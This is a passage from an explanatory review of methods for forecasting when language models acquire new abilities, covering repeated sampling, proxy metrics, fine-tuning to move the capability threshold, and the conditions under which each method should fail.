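On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt, Hu and colleagues found that performance improved faster as models got larger. A forecast from the smallest models would therefore have been too low, which is more dangerous than one that is too high if the ability is harmful. Multiplied subskills can't produce this curve if each subskill follows the formula. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several circuits for the task, and that one that is weak in small models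 improves faster and eventually overtakes the others. A curve based on two circuits fitted the data better than a straight line, but curves with more adjustable numbers usually do. On the other three tasks, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even in 100,000 samples.

The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small gains.

### Longer forecasts from later starting points

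Later work has extended the range of forecasts, mostly by starting from models that already have some of the ability. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted nearly the same formula to accuracy on 12 benchmarks, using training computation in place of model size. They predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of two percentage points. But they used only models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so their formula describes how an ability grows after it has appeared.

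Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a finer measure that may help earlier in training. They give a model an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each token, for example how often the expert's token is among its top five guesses. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict much of its solution. They used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation.

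That forecast extends over 18 times as much training, but within one run of one model. On some benchmarks, the method also did clearly worse than at least one of the simpler methods. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues showed that the measure could be extrapolated, but they did not show that it would predict accuracy.

We should expect exceptions to any forecasting method that relies on a regular curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined existing collections of models and found that, more often than not, performance on a task followed no predictable law. Sudden breakthroughs, reversals and curves with no trend were all common.

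Researchers have also tried to forecast from fewer samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between one and 100 samples per problem to predict how many problems a model would solve with up to 1,000 attempts at each. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that such forecasts need an extra assumption about how difficulty varies between problems. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems with one attempt at each. It might have a 1% chance on every problem, or it might always solve 1% of them and never the rest. With 100 attempts at each, it would solve about 63% in the first case and still only 1% in the second. More samples per problem rule out some possibilities, but the same uncertainty remains about problems the model solves more rarely.

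### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, address the harder case, in which every available model scores at chance. They find that fine-tuning small models on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, at a higher pretraining loss. More fine-tuning data moves this loss threshold further. They measure the shift with different amounts of data, then extrapolate to estimate where the threshold would be with almost none.

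They model the score as flat until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold *E*, and as rising in a straight line after that. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

After fitting *k*, α and *C*, they set *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The smallest useful fine-tuning sets often had a few hundred examples, so they have to extrapolate the curve well below that range.

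Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the smallest model and used the larger ones to find the true threshold. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of that threshold. This worked on all four tasks they tried, and they then removed the later checkpoints to see how early it would have worked:

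| Task | Computation at the threshold, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

The school mathematics result is less secure than the rest, because one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

A small error in the forecast loss can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored 0.16% at best. They forecast a threshold about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they estimate would take roughly 325 billion parameters to reach. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would change the forecast size by a factor of more than two. No LLaMA 2 model is large enough to test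 the forecast.

The method makes sense if small models have most of what a task requires and lack only a little relevant practice. This fits the earlier finding that models with the component skills need few examples to learn to combine them. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of a new structure or brings out an ability the small model already had. In the second case, the original test would have underestimated the model.

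### Where each method should fail

The forecasts that start before the jump each depend on a different assumption:

| Method | What has to be true | Furthest tested forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the previous-token head | A necessary part forms before the whole circuit | About 1.2 times the training steps |
| Repeated sampling | Small models sometimes succeed, and improve at a steady rate | 2.6 times the computation |
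| Fine-tuning small models | Small models lack only some relevant practice | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation |

Watching for a component fails when nobody knows the circuit behind the ability. Howe and Dong could forecast induction because other researchers had already worked out its circuit, and the grokking results show that general-purpose signals are an unreliable substitute. Howe lists the need for a known circuit first among the obstacles to using the method on the most advanced models, since the abilities that worry people most don't have one. Sampling and fine-tuning can be used without a known circuit, but both require a task with checkable answers, and fine-tuning also requires examples of the ability.

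Repeated sampling should fail to forecast a first-order jump. If the structure behind an ability is absent below the threshold and nearly complete above it, the rare successes of small models come from some other source, such as guessing or a weaker method, and their growth can't be used to predict the jump. Fine-tuning might still work, because it supplies training examples, and in the theory of Lavie and colleagues more examples push the network past the threshold. But a score that jumps at the threshold would not fit the gradual rise in Snell and colleagues' formula.

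None of the methods works when a model is too small to learn the ability. Dong describes a task in which models infer labels from a few examples in the prompt. Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters learned it after about 3,900 steps, roughly five times as many as they needed for induction. The model with 160 million parameters needed about 12,400 steps, so the same multiple would have predicted learning far too early. The model with 70 million parameters had induction heads but never learned the task in 143,000 steps, so a forecaster who treated induction as the precursor would have wrongly predicted that it would. Sampling from a model below the minimum size, or fine-tuning it, would also not show the size at which the ability becomes possible.

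Chance differences between training runs add an error that none of the forecasts across model size has measured. Hu and colleagues and Snell and colleagues used one training run per size in each series, so their curves can't separate the effect of size from the chance variation reported in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Howe used 30 seeds, which avoids this problem for induction, but the timing of the transitions differed by a factor of only 1.31, so the method has not yet been tested on an ability whose timing varies widely.
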